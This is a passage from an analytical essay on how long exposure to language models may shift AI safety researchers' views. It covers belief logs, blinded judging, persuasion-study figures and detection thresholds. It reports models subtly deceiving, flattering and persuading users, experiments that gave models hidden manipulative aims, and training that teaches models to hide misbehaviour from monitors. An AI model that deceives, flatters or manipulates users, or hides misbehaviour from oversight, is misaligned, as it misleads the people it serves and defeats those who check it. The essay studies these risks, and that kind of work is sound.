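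Comparing oneself with researchers outside the laboratories creates a different problem. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the top models are closed to everyone except their developers. Krueger, a researcher quoted in the article, says many of his peers feel they have to join industry to work on state-of-the-art models. The academics left for comparison may therefore know less about the newest systems, or may have turned down industry jobs because they were already more worried about AI.

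Few colleagues avoid models entirely, so it may be more practical to compare people with different kinds of exposure. For example, two researchers might both use a model for code, but only one discusses AI risk with it. Comparing them can show whether the discussions have an additional effect, but not whether coding with a model has one, because both have done it. It is also easier for a colleague to stop discussing AI risk with models for three months than to write every line of code by hand for that long.

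Another option is to compare groups that use different companies' models. If researchers who mainly talk with one company's models become less worried, while similar researchers who use another company's models do not, something about the first company's models or their users is a likely cause. If both groups change equally, the cause is unclear, because the models could have influenced them in the same way or both groups could have responded to the same news.

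### Reading entries without knowing their order

The comparisons so far have used only credences. Comparing reasons requires a judge, and a judge who knows which entry came later may read it differently. They might assume the later view is wiser because the researcher has had longer to think. If they also know that the researcher spent the spring with a model, they might look for damage to the researcher's reasoning and mistake ordinary changes of wording for it.

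The remedy is to hide the order of the entries from the judge. A third person copies the reasons from two entries onto separate sheets, leaving out the dates, the credences and the hours of exposure. They also leave out details that would reveal the order, such as the words "One did so in March" in the invented April entry. They then shuffle the sheets and give them to the judge, who estimates what credence each set of reasons would support.

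Suppose the judge estimates 28 per cent from the January reasons and 27 per cent from the July reasons, but the researcher's own credence fell from 30 to 18 per cent. The written reasons then explain almost none of the fall. The researcher should look for a reason they left out, or consider that something other than reasons changed their mind. If the judge's estimates fall as far as the researcher's did, the reasons have changed too. The judge can then check each new reason against a list of the main results and events of those months.

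Judges should also read entries from unexposed colleagues, mixed in with the rest. A judge might find everyone's July reasons weaker than their January ones, perhaps because people get bored of filling in the form. The researcher can remove this common change by applying the difference-in-differences calculation to the judge's estimates.

Even when the order is hidden, clues in the writing may still let the judge tell which entry is later. To test this, the judge can guess the later entry in each of ten pairs. Someone guessing at random would get nine or more right about 1 per cent of the time, so a score of nine would be strong evidence that the judge could tell. Some clues can't be removed without losing the point of the entry. The invented April reason that "the models I use explain their mistakes openly when I ask" shows that the researcher has been talking with models, but it is also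 the reason that most needs an outside opinion. The third person could change it to "current models explain their mistakes openly", which hides the personal contact but also how the researcher came to believe it.

Two judges with opposite views on AI risk would be better than one, since each would probably be more critical of different reasons. MIT Sloan recommends parallel AI agents as judges for business use, but the reasons against letting a model keep the log also apply to letting one judge. Human judges who use a model every day may also have picked up its way of seeing things, so it is worth asking about their exposure before they start.

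## Limiting the exposure instead of detecting its effects

Logs, forecasts and comparison groups can only detect the effects of exposure after it has happened. A researcher who opens the log in July has already spent six months with the model. If those months convinced them that most failures will appear early and small, their January entry about unrecoverable failures will look naive to them, and they will probably decide that they have learned something, whether or not they have. By July they may also have published papers or changed jobs because of the new view. Critics worried by this would rather limit the exposure.

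### Why Alfour thinks nobody is immune

Alfour makes this case in his *Dialogue* with Dalrymple and in the comments below it. He argues that people fine-tune their brains on whatever they spend time with, borrowing the machine-learning term for training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Someone who sees A followed by B a thousand times will think of B whenever A appears, whatever they believe about the connection. Someone who must inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden will develop a taste in them. Someone who spends long enough with a group of people, even stupid people, will start to picture the group's reactions when weighing a question.

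This can all happen without an error in reasoning, so a detached attitude doesn't prevent it. Alfour thinks it happens by default to anyone who takes no precautions. His examples outside AI include public intellectuals whose views shift to suit their audiences. *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* recommends using chatbots as little as possible. One reader of the post doubted that a model with no memory of earlier chats could influence someone over many conversations. On Alfour's account it could, because the person remembers the earlier chats.

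If everything changes people in this way, a researcher who stops using models will be changed by whatever replaces them, perhaps a forum full of people with strong opinions about AI. Alfour answers that only some sources keep a person in contact with things they can check. He compares heavy use of models to having 90 per cent of one's interactions on New Atheist forums. He also advises people to reason only about situations one or two changes away from what they can observe. Most beliefs about superintelligence concern situations much further away than that, so little in daily life would correct them.

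He accepts some exposure. He thinks it can be useful to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking well enough to apply it with effort, and his low opinion of Claude comes from using it in chats and in the code editor Cursor. He objects to people spending a thousand hours with models and treating the result as evidence.

### Dalrymple's reply

Dalrymple accepts much of this. He thinks some models were strong enough to have such effects in 2024, probably starting with Anthropic's Opus 3. He also agrees that correction after the fact comes too late. He argues that a person who has changed and tries to act as if they hadn't will be in conflict with themselves and may not be able to keep it up.

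He recommends that users shape the conversation as it happens. They should know that a model's approval reinforces some of their thoughts, and that the model can less obviously discourage others by suddenly seeming less intelligent or less present. They should insist on honesty, learn to detect subtle deceptions and push back, so that the overall effect on them is "a deal you endorse". He thinks users have enough influence to do this because a model's behaviour changes more per word of conversation than theirs does. Alfour doesn't think the two kinds of change are comparable, and expects models to amplify whichever parts of a user's personality are least tied to reality.

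*Testing cognitive flourishing* sets out a similar approach in a contract that Claude reads at the start of each session. On any matter of substance, the user and the model must each state an opinion and submit it to challenge. The model may refuse to continue if the user seems to have stopped thinking, and its reasons go into a log for later sessions. The author compares thinking to a muscle, which people protect by training it. But the contract acknowledges that a model's tendency to flatter, which this safeguard is meant to counter, could also distort the model's decisions about when to refuse.

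Alfour called Dalrymple's advice harmful. He argued that a user who pushes back on increasingly subtle deceptions until they find no more has more likely reached the limit of what they can notice than stopped the deception. He compared this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", training a model against the signals researchers use to catch its misbehaviour. The model may learn to hide the signals and keep the behaviour.

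A therapist who writes as DaystarEld describes a case of false reassurance in *Folie à Machine* (2026). A childhood friend had produced nearly 5,000 pages of conversation with a chatbot while trying to unify Newton, Einstein and quantum physics. The friend believed he was being careful because he had asked the chatbot to check for errors hundreds of times, and it always admitted a mistake when he pointed one out. Each admission made the rest look more reliable, but it showed only that the chatbot would admit the errors he could find himself.

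Even specialists can miss errors they are looking for. In *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, Alice Blair, who works in machine learning, reports asking OpenAI's o3-mini-high, long since surpassed by newer models, for deceptive arguments about the field. Blair knew each argument contained a flaw and had a hint about where it was, but still couldn't find it. The arguments were about an area of machine learning that Blair knew less well, and the model failed to produce equally deceptive ones on topics Blair knew thoroughly. This was one person's informal test, but AI risk also has many areas that any given researcher knows less well.

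Dalrymple replied that he had never claimed the deceptions stop, and that he still encounters subtle ones every day. He blames a training process in which a less intelligent system controls the rewards of a more intelligent one, and believes he can perceive a more truth-seeking tendency underneath. His reply answers the charge that he no longer notices any deception, but he can't infer how many deceptions he misses from the ones he catches.

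### What would count for either side

Both men think long exposure changes people, but they disagree about whether a person can control the change while it is happening. Dalrymple's standard is that the person should endorse the effects. This is a weak test if the person applies it afterwards, because successful manipulation would also leave them content. It is more demanding if they apply it beforehand. In January, for example, a researcher could write that it would be acceptable to become more patient with a model's mistakes, but not to stop thinking about unrecoverable failures. Blair tries to do something similar by staying open to correction from his past self.

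Alfour said it would count against him if a user pushed back on a couple of lies and no subtler ones followed, since the model may really have stopped lying. A researcher using the model can't confirm this by looking harder, but a colleague could help by planting known deceptions in some of the transcripts. The share of planted deceptions that the researcher finds gives an estimate of how many real ones they are missing. The figures below are invented.

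| | January | June, if the researcher notices less | June, if the model deceives less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deceptions found | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of planted deceptions found | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| Estimated number of real deceptions | 20 | 20 | 5 |

The two Junes look identical to the researcher. The middle column would support Alfour, and the last column would support Dalrymple. The estimate depends on the planted examples being about as hard to spot as the real ones. Neither man has proposed or tried such a test.

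Dalrymple reports one precaution that Alfour might approve of. In late 2024, and again in the second quarter of 2025, he took a week's break from models and talked with people to help him decide whether to go further. He doesn't report what they told him, or what would have made him stop. A passing enthusiasm would probably fade in a week, but associations built up over a thousand hours could easily last longer. A researcher could learn more from a break by writing a log entry just before it and another on the last day. If their credence moves back towards its old level during a week without relevant news, recent contact with the model was probably sustaining the change. If it doesn't move, they may have learned something, or drifted too far for a week away to make a difference.

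### Breaks, company and a first opinion

DaystarEld points out that a drug trip or meditation retreat ends and people go back to others who disagree with them, whereas model use has no natural end. Breaks therefore need to be scheduled. DaystarEld also recommends norms like those around psychedelic drugs, where people have learned that taking them alone is risky and that talking about the experience afterwards helps.

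A second person is most useful if they form their own opinion. *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation*, a forum proposal about much more powerful systems, would have two operators work on the same question, record their findings separately and investigate any serious discrepancy. It would also cap the work at two hours a day to limit fatigue. The advice to read model output only when rested has little other support, but it takes almost no effort to follow. A researcher who has spent the day coding with a model can leave the model's four-page argument about takeover risk until the morning.

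Several organisations ask people to think before they consult a model. Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* tells one lab's members to write first drafts without AI, on the grounds that unused skills decline. DemocracyNext's *AI Policy* allows people to use AI to test their thinking but not to produce first drafts of research. Writing a paragraph before consulting a model would also help researchers notice drift, because it would preserve their own framing and let them see which parts disappear after the conversation.

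### The rules at GPAI Policy Lab

The most relevant organisational rules are in GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, which contains four firm restrictions that an AI policy organisation places on its own staff. Tom David, who published it, says he has never seen this type of document anywhere else.

| Staff should not | They may still |
|---|---|
| Ask AI for value judgements, such as whether to publish a note or who is right in a disagreement | Ask how different schools of thought would approach a dilemma, or for arguments on each side |
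| Use AI at work for metaphysical conversation or to manage emotions and relationships | Ask it to find unclear passages in a difficult message they have drafted |
| Talk with AI for over 90 minutes on one high-stakes topic without talking to a person | Spend hours with it on debugging or layout |
| Turn to AI first for reasoning and analysis | Work out an argument alone, then ask AI to test it |

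Staff also watch for warning signs, such as finding it hard to form a position without consulting AI, or feeling that AI always confirms their intuitions when no recent conversation has changed their mind. Within a team, the signs include people citing a model as an authority in meetings, or getting worse at defending their written work aloud while the writing itself stays good. Anyone who notices a sign in themselves should do the task involved alone, without AI, and talk to a colleague or manager.

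David argues that willpower isn't enough because people often don't notice these changes, whereas a specific rule at least lets them notice when they break it. He thinks too much caution is less harmful than too little. The policy is based on the organisation's expectations about AI, internal discussion and some empirical evidence, but he reports no results from it. Readers of *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* objected that the rules would prohibit some good uses of AI. One pointed out that repeatedly redrafting an argument in response to a model's criticism can be worthwhile and can easily take more than 90 minutes.

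The time limit seems better suited to sudden spirals than to slow drift. In the invented log, the researcher spent 15 hours discussing AI risk between January and April, or about 15 minutes each working day, and at that pace would never reach the 90-minute limit. The ban on metaphysical conversation would help more, since it would rule out, at work, the kind of talk about goodness that restored Dalrymple's old belief. Secondary exposure is also a problem if the person the researcher consults uses the same model every day.

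### What a researcher gives up

A researcher who avoids models gives up evidence about them. Dalrymple accepted the risk to his own judgement to get that evidence, but Alfour replied that Dalrymple underrated how much his judgement mattered, and that the world needed people of his calibre too much to lose them in this way. A commenter on Blair's post wanted everyone to at least consider never talking to a model. Blair answered that anyone so cautious should also avoid people who talk to models. Blair still thought models were worth using because they made safety research faster, but called this a bet that might fail.

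People may be able to get much of the evidence with less exposure than they now accept. If an experienced person can judge a new model in two hours, as Dalrymple claims, most of their later hours with it add little. But he thinks this skill takes over 1,000 hours to acquire, so mainly people who have already had that exposure could cut back this way.

A researcher who wants to limit exposure should probably cut back first on discussing AI risk with models, because a model's thoughtful remarks on the subject are weak evidence, while watching whether it reports an impossible test is informative. This would reduce flattery and repeated framing, though months of friendly help with code could still build familiarity.

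### A stopping rule in the log

A log can help limit exposure if the researcher decides in advance how large a shift should make them stop. Blair suggests a similar precaution, in which one predicts, before talking to a model, how one might update, and examines any other change with extra care. In January, the researcher could write: "If my credence is ever eight points or more from where the listed events should have put it, I will stop discussing AI risk with models for a month and show my entries to two named colleagues."

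In the invented log, this rule would have taken effect in April, when the credence was nine points below where the March release should have put it. The rule must also measure change from the first entry. If the credence fell by four points every quarter with no listed event, from 30 in January to 26, 22, 18 and 14, a rule that compared each entry with the previous one would never take effect, while one that measured from January would have the researcher stop in July. The threshold has to be larger than the ordinary variation in the researcher's answers, which they can judge from a few entries made before heavy exposure begins. A second trigger could apply to the researcher's reasons, for example when a January premise disappears without the event that was supposed to weaken it.

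The rule commits the researcher only to stop and ask, so it doesn't force them to keep an outdated view. A promise about the conclusion would be easier to break. *Take precautionary measures* describes grandparents who announced publicly that they would not buy a timeshare, then accepted a free holiday that required several hours alone with a salesman, and bought one. They had promised not to buy but had set no limit on the time they would spend with a salesman. This is a single family story, but it suggests limiting the exposure itself.

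The colleagues should also decide whether the rule applies and when the researcher may resume. If they find good reasons for the shift in the log, they can agree on a new starting figure, and the researcher will have lost a month of conversation to a false alarm. A researcher who decides alone may keep moving the limit. In early 2025 Blair expected to remain safe for a couple of months and to become suspicious of models at about the level of GPT-5. One commenter asked why Blair should be the one to decide, since stronger models might already be influencing Blair by then. Blair later reviewed the question and thought the time to stop was closer but had not yet come.

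Blair acknowledges that a model could steer a person within the range they had allowed, and that a sufficiently capable model could talk them out of the commitment. An unsupported fall of seven points would not trigger the rule above, and a colleague could enforce the rule only if the researcher kept sending honest entries.

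## How far conversations with AI move people, and whether one person's record would show it

A researcher who agrees to stop after an unexplained shift of eight points needs to know whether eight points is a lot. That depends on how far conversations with AI usually move people, and on how much the researcher's own answers vary when nothing has influenced them. If the usual shift is smaller than this ordinary variation, the researcher won't be able to detect it in a log.

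### The effect of a single conversation

The largest recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuading others. It included four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Their partner was either a human or one of several leading models. The experimenters told the models to persuade by providing information, and did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a model.

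The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for changing people's minds. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
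| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

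Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. This is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't prove that making more claims caused more persuasion. But a safety researcher who asks a model for a thorough account of takeover risk also gets dozens of claims within seconds, even though nobody has told the model to persuade.

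Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI had moved attitudes by 12.9 points at the time, and 1.9 points remained (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This should reassure someone who has one long conversation about AI risk and then leaves the subject alone. But the effect has less time to fade if a researcher talks with a model again the next morning. If the lasting part of each conversation added up, eight conversations would leave a shift of about 15 points. Hearing the same arguments again might add very little, though. No experiment has tested whether the effects add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

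An average can also hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person who reported their belief after every message. OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person favoured, usually over four turns. Most of the claims were general, such as "Social media are making people stupid", but some people chose a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job.

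When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 of these people by the path their beliefs took, one group of 44 had moved by about 4 points on average and the other 40 by about 44 points. The second group moved early and then went part of the way back. The sorting method always produces separate groups, and here it mostly split people by how far they had moved, so there may not be two kinds of person. Even so, the average shift of about 23 points describes neither group well, so a researcher can't assume that they moved by the average amount.

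Because the effect peaks early, a researcher who fills in the form right after a long conversation about AI risk may record a shift that partly fades within days. Writing entries on fixed dates helps to avoid this, and the exposure line could include the number of days since the last such conversation.

### Whether people notice

The experiments on writing assistants give the most direct evidence on whether people notice AI influencing them. When Jakesch and colleagues gave people an assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media, most of them did not notice the bias or realise that it was influencing them, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the experimenters, said that writing this way doesn't feel like being persuaded because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

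Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues later studied the same kind of influence in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty with an AI assistant that suggested biased completions. Their attitudes converged towards the AI's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

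Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 12 or 13 points out of 100. This figure comes from a news summary, so it is less certain than those of Hackenburg and colleagues. The summary also reports that people's attitudes moved even when they did not accept the suggested text, so rejecting a model's wording may protect a researcher less than it seems to.

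According to The Transmitter, most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and their attitudes shifted whether or not the experimenters had warned them about the bias beforehand. Telling them afterwards did not reverse the shift. This supports the critics who think detection comes too late. A researcher who discovers in July that a model has influenced them cannot count on the discovery to restore their January view, and would have to work through the reasons again.

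Checking each idea a model suggests has a different weakness, because the model also selects which ideas a person sees, as one did for the people in *Reactive Writers*. A safety researcher could check ten of a model's points about interpretability, find them all sound, and never think about a point it left out.

People are also poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants had little chance to look anything up during the conversation. A safety researcher knows the literature and can check a citation, so the problem is probably smaller on familiar subjects.

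A transcript that looks harmless is weak evidence that the conversation had little effect, so reading transcripts for signs of manipulation cannot reliably replace recording beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* compared several automated methods of detecting manipulation with the actual belief shifts of its participants, who had asked a model for everyday advice. In some conversations, the experimenters had given the model a hidden aim, such as steering the user towards paid products. Whether the detectors found manipulative strategies was almost unrelated to how far a person's belief had moved. Language models' direct predictions of belief change correlated moderately with the actual shifts (about 0.3 to 0.5) but consistently underestimated their size.

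### How far people move one another on AI risk

None of these experiments measured beliefs about AI catastrophe. The best baseline for those beliefs is the 2023 adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing online or in video calls, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well by the end, yet the worried group's median forecast fell by only five points and the sceptics' median hardly moved.

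Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The arguments may therefore have had even less effect than the medians suggest.

The organisers chose these participants because they disagreed strongly, and everyone knew that the other side held the opposite view. A researcher getting help with code has less reason to be on guard, so a model might still shift that researcher's views on AI risk. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind by someone they trust would suggest that important new information had appeared. If a model changed those peers' views, this reasonable habit of learning from trusted peers would spread the shift to people who had never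 used the model.

The views of a live audience moved further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a Harvard event where 89 people gave an estimate before and after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Their average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, but the change depended on how much each person already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change |
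|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so the 4-point fall could easily be chance. The survey offered seven broad bands instead of exact percentages, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people reporting the results. Still, the pattern suggests that people who know the arguments well have less to learn from hearing them again, and are harder to move.

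Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Flattery might likewise make a researcher more confident in a credence without changing it. The persuasion experiments are a poor guide to this effect, because GPT-5 argued against the participants' views in the study by Moore and colleagues.

### What may differ for a safety researcher

Most participants in the AI experiments were paid volunteers with no special knowledge of the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller but still substantial among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This result and the Harvard figures suggest that one conversation about AI risk would move a safety researcher less than it would move a member of the public.

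Rating agreement with a policy at 60 out of 100 also differs from giving an event a 60 per cent chance, and attitudes may be easier to change than probabilities people have published and defended. The models in these studies were also trying to change people's minds, whereas most of a researcher's conversations with AI have another purpose.

But the experiments mostly measured one conversation per topic, and a researcher may have hundreds. They also could not include the kind of evidence Dalrymple says he got from long experience with the models. A reasonable guess is that a single session moves an expert by a few points at most and that repeated sessions could move them much further. Experiments support only the first part of this guess, and only indirectly.

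### The smallest shift a log can show

Hackenburg and colleagues could detect an effect of 1.9 points because they averaged data from thousands of people, which cancels out most individual variation. A researcher has only their own entries. If they write 27 per cent one day and 33 another without changing their underlying view, a later entry of 24 may not reflect a change either.

Suppose that a researcher's repeated reports of an unchanged credence vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. When the researcher subtracts one entry from another, both entries contribute variation, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. Ordinary variation will keep the difference within 1.96 standard deviations 95 per cent of the time. With n entries before the exposure and n after it, the difference between the two averages must therefore exceed

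1.96 × 5 × √(1/n + 1/n)

to stand out from the noise. With one entry on each side, this is 13.9 points. With four on each side it is 6.9, because an average of four independent entries varies half as much as a single entry.

The 5 points is an assumption, and some people's answers will be steadier than others'. The table shows how the threshold changes.

| Standard deviation of repeated answers | One entry on each side | Four on each side | Twelve on each side |
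|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 points | 13.9 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 8 points | 22.2 | 11.1 | 6.4 |

We can use the middle row to judge which of the measured shifts would be visible if they happened to one researcher. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different scales.

| Shift | Size | One entry on each side | Four on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy conversation with AI, immediately afterwards | 14 points | Borderline | Visible |
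| The same effect five to ten months later | 2 points | Hidden | Hidden |
| Policy conversation with an elite debater | 8 points | Hidden | Visible |
| Biased writing assistant | 12–13 points | Hidden | Visible |
| Debate with GPT-5, people who moved most | 44 points | Visible | Visible |
| Debate with GPT-5, people who barely moved | 4 points | Hidden | Hidden |
| Harvard event, little familiarity | 12 points | Hidden | Visible |
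| Harvard event, a great deal of familiarity | 3 points | Hidden | Hidden |
| Eight weeks of argument about AI risk, worried group's median | 5 points | Hidden | Hidden |

A researcher who writes one entry in January and one in July would miss almost every effect in this table. With four entries before the exposure and four after it, the researcher would detect most of the immediate effects on ordinary people, but not the effect that lasted for months or the change among people who already knew the arguments. Detecting a shift of 1.9 points would take about 54 entries on each side, which is four and a half years of monthly entries before the exposure and as many after it.

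This strengthens the case for limiting exposure, since a log may miss some shifts and detect others late. But the shifts it misses are small. A fall from 30 to 27 per cent would rarely change what a researcher decides to work on, and small shifts that kept accumulating in the same direction would eventually show up in the log. However, a small shift that affected most of the field at once could matter a great deal, and only a comparison between large groups would reveal it.

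If a researcher's view has really fallen by 14 points, the size of the threshold, ordinary variation will push the recorded difference below 14 about half the time, and the shift will be missed. To have a four-in-five chance of being detected, a shift has to be about 20 points with one entry on each side, or about 10 points with four entries on each side.

The calculation also shows a problem with the previous section's rule that the researcher should stop after a gap of eight points. If they compare one new entry with one old one, ordinary variation will produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The nine-point gap in the invented April entry would arise by chance about one time in five if the January prediction of 35 per cent was as variable as an ordinary entry, and about one time in fourteen if the prediction was exactly right. The missing and reversed reasons in that entry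 were better grounds for concern than the number. Averaging four entries made before heavy exposure would help, but a single new entry would still have to differ from that average by 11 points to stand out from ordinary variation.

### Estimating the variation

A researcher can replace the assumed 5 points with their own figure by writing several entries before any heavy exposure begins, though a few entries give only a rough estimate. If four entries have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 3 to 19. With eight entries and the same standard deviation, the range is 3 to 10.

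The entries also have to be independent. If a researcher repeats remembered answers, their judgement will look steadier than it is, and a later change from 30 to 27 could seem significant when they have only answered afresh for the first time. Four entries made during the same gloomy month are also all affected by the same mood. If the four entries on each side have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the threshold rises from 7 points to about 11. The log's monthly spacing and shuffled claims should reduce both problems but won't eliminate them.

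A before-and-after comparison suits a short project better than six months of steady contact, since the researcher's view may keep moving throughout those six months. For the longer period, they can fit a straight line through the monthly entries. With seven entries from January to July and a standard deviation of 5 points, the line has to fall by about 11 points in total to stand out from the ordinary variation between entries. The fall from 30 to 15 per cent described at the start would usually pass this test, but a fall from 30 to 24 would usually fail it.

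Tracking many claims makes false alarms more likely. If a researcher tracks ten claims and the answers vary independently, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will cross the 95 per cent threshold even though no view has changed. The researcher should therefore choose one or two main claims in advance and treat a crossing on any other claim as a reason to keep watching it.

### Small credences

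Percentage points work reasonably well for a credence near 30 per cent, but badly for one near 1 per cent. A sceptic whose estimate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 has halved it, but the change is only half a point. An estimate of 1 per cent can't fall by 14 points, so the thresholds above would never detect a fall.

Comparing odds avoids this problem, which also arises when comparing groups that start far apart. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The first change is 250 times as large in percentage points, but it divides the odds by 1.33, while the second multiplies them by 1.2. The two changes would therefore take similar amounts of evidence to justify.

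The researcher converts each credence p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), then averages and subtracts as before. Equal differences in log odds multiply the odds by equal factors. Near 30 per cent, a standard deviation of 5 points is about 0.24 in log odds. With one entry on each side, the threshold is 0.66, so the odds must change by a factor of about 1.9 to reach it. With four entries on each side, the factor is about 1.4.

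| Starting credence | Must fall below | Or rise above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 0.52% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.052% | 0.19% |

The table uses one entry on each side. It also assumes that answers vary by the same factor at every level, which is probably too optimistic for small credences because few people can feel the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. Suppose a sceptic with a steady view writes 0.5, 1, 2 and 1 per cent in four successive entries. The standard deviation in log odds is about 0.57, so a single later entry would have to differ from a single earlier one by a factor of nearly five to stand out from this variation. With four entries on each side, a factor of 2.2 would be enough.

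To illustrate a fairly informative question about AI, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic at 1 per cent who would move to 3.37 per cent if a certain event happened and to 0.41 per cent if it didn't. These shifts are tiny in percentage points, but they change the odds by factors of about 3.4 and 2.5, so with four entries on each side the sceptic's log would probably show either one. The form must accept decimals, because a sceptic who rounds to whole percentages would record 0.41 as zero, which has no log odds.

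## Whether a record can tell drift from learning

Suppose a researcher's credence in an AI catastrophe averaged 30 per cent over four entries before a long project with a model, and 18 per cent over four entries after it. If their answers ordinarily vary by about 5 points, a 12-point fall is too large to be chance. But either learning or drift could have caused it, so the researcher has to check the rest of the log, starting with the reasons recorded there.

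### Four checks on a new reason

For each reason that appears only in the later entries, the researcher can ask:

- Can they state it without mentioning the model?
- Was it available before the exposure?
- Does it persuade a colleague who did not have the conversations?
- Would it have counted as evidence by the standards in the old entry?

The table applies these proposed checks to two reasons from the invented April entry, and to one the researcher would have had if three teams had found planted aims in blind tests.

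| | Three teams found planted aims | Most failures will appear early and small | Models explain their mistakes openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated without the model | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Available before the exposure | No, the results are new | Yes, the argument is old | Yes, models did this in January |
| Persuades an unexposed colleague | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Counted by January's standards | Yes, the entry named it | No, the entry assumed large failures | No |

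The result about planted aims looks like learning, and the remark about open explanations looks doubtful. The argument about early failures is hard to classify. A reason that came from drift can also pass any of the checks, and one that came from learning can fail them.

To state a reason without the model, the researcher writes it as a claim about the world, with a source a colleague could look up. "Models explain their mistakes openly" becomes a claim about how often particular models admit errors in particular tests, and the researcher may realise they don't have that figure. But models are good at writing arguments that stand on their own, so a weak reason can pass this check because the model phrased it well. The check can also reject a good reason, because people know things they can't put into words. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom,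 and Dalrymple says something similar about his evidence.

The date of a reason matters because an old argument could have persuaded the researcher earlier. If in 2023 they read the case for expecting early, small failures and were not persuaded, they should ask what has changed. The model may have repeated the argument until it seemed obvious, or the researcher may have properly understood it for the first time, as a student can read a proof many times before seeing why it works. A new reason isn't always better, because new safety papers appear constantly and someone who wants reassurance can cite only the encouraging ones.

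A colleague's reaction is informative if they hear the reason stated plainly and report how much it changes their credence. But a bad argument may persuade them too, especially if they have already met it through other people who use the same model, and they may be unmoved by a good one because they had already taken it into account. For example, if the colleague wrote 15 per cent in January partly because they expected early failures to be small, hearing that argument again should not change their credence. The researcher should therefore also ask whether the colleague accepts the reason.

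The January entry's line on what would change the credence records the researcher's standards at that time. If the line is too loose, almost any good news will satisfy it. It may also be too narrow, since people often fail to foresee what will rightly persuade them. Exposure before January may already have influenced it.

To illustrate the combined strength of the checks with invented rates, suppose that 70 per cent of learned reasons pass any given check, but only 40 per cent of drifted ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a reason was learned by 1.75, and a failure halves them. Starting from even odds, four passes would raise the probability of learning to about 90 per cent, four failures would lower it to about 6 per cent, and two of each would leave it at about 43 per cent. This calculation treats the checks as independent, but a well-phrased argument will tend to pass several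 at once, so real results should count for less.

### True reasons that a model has selected

Checking reasons one at a time cannot reveal what a model left out. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 100-round conversation between a chatbot and a user who is unsure whether a claim is true. In each round, the user states her current opinion, and the chatbot sees two facts that bear on the claim and gives her one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. She then updates her credence by Bayes' rule.

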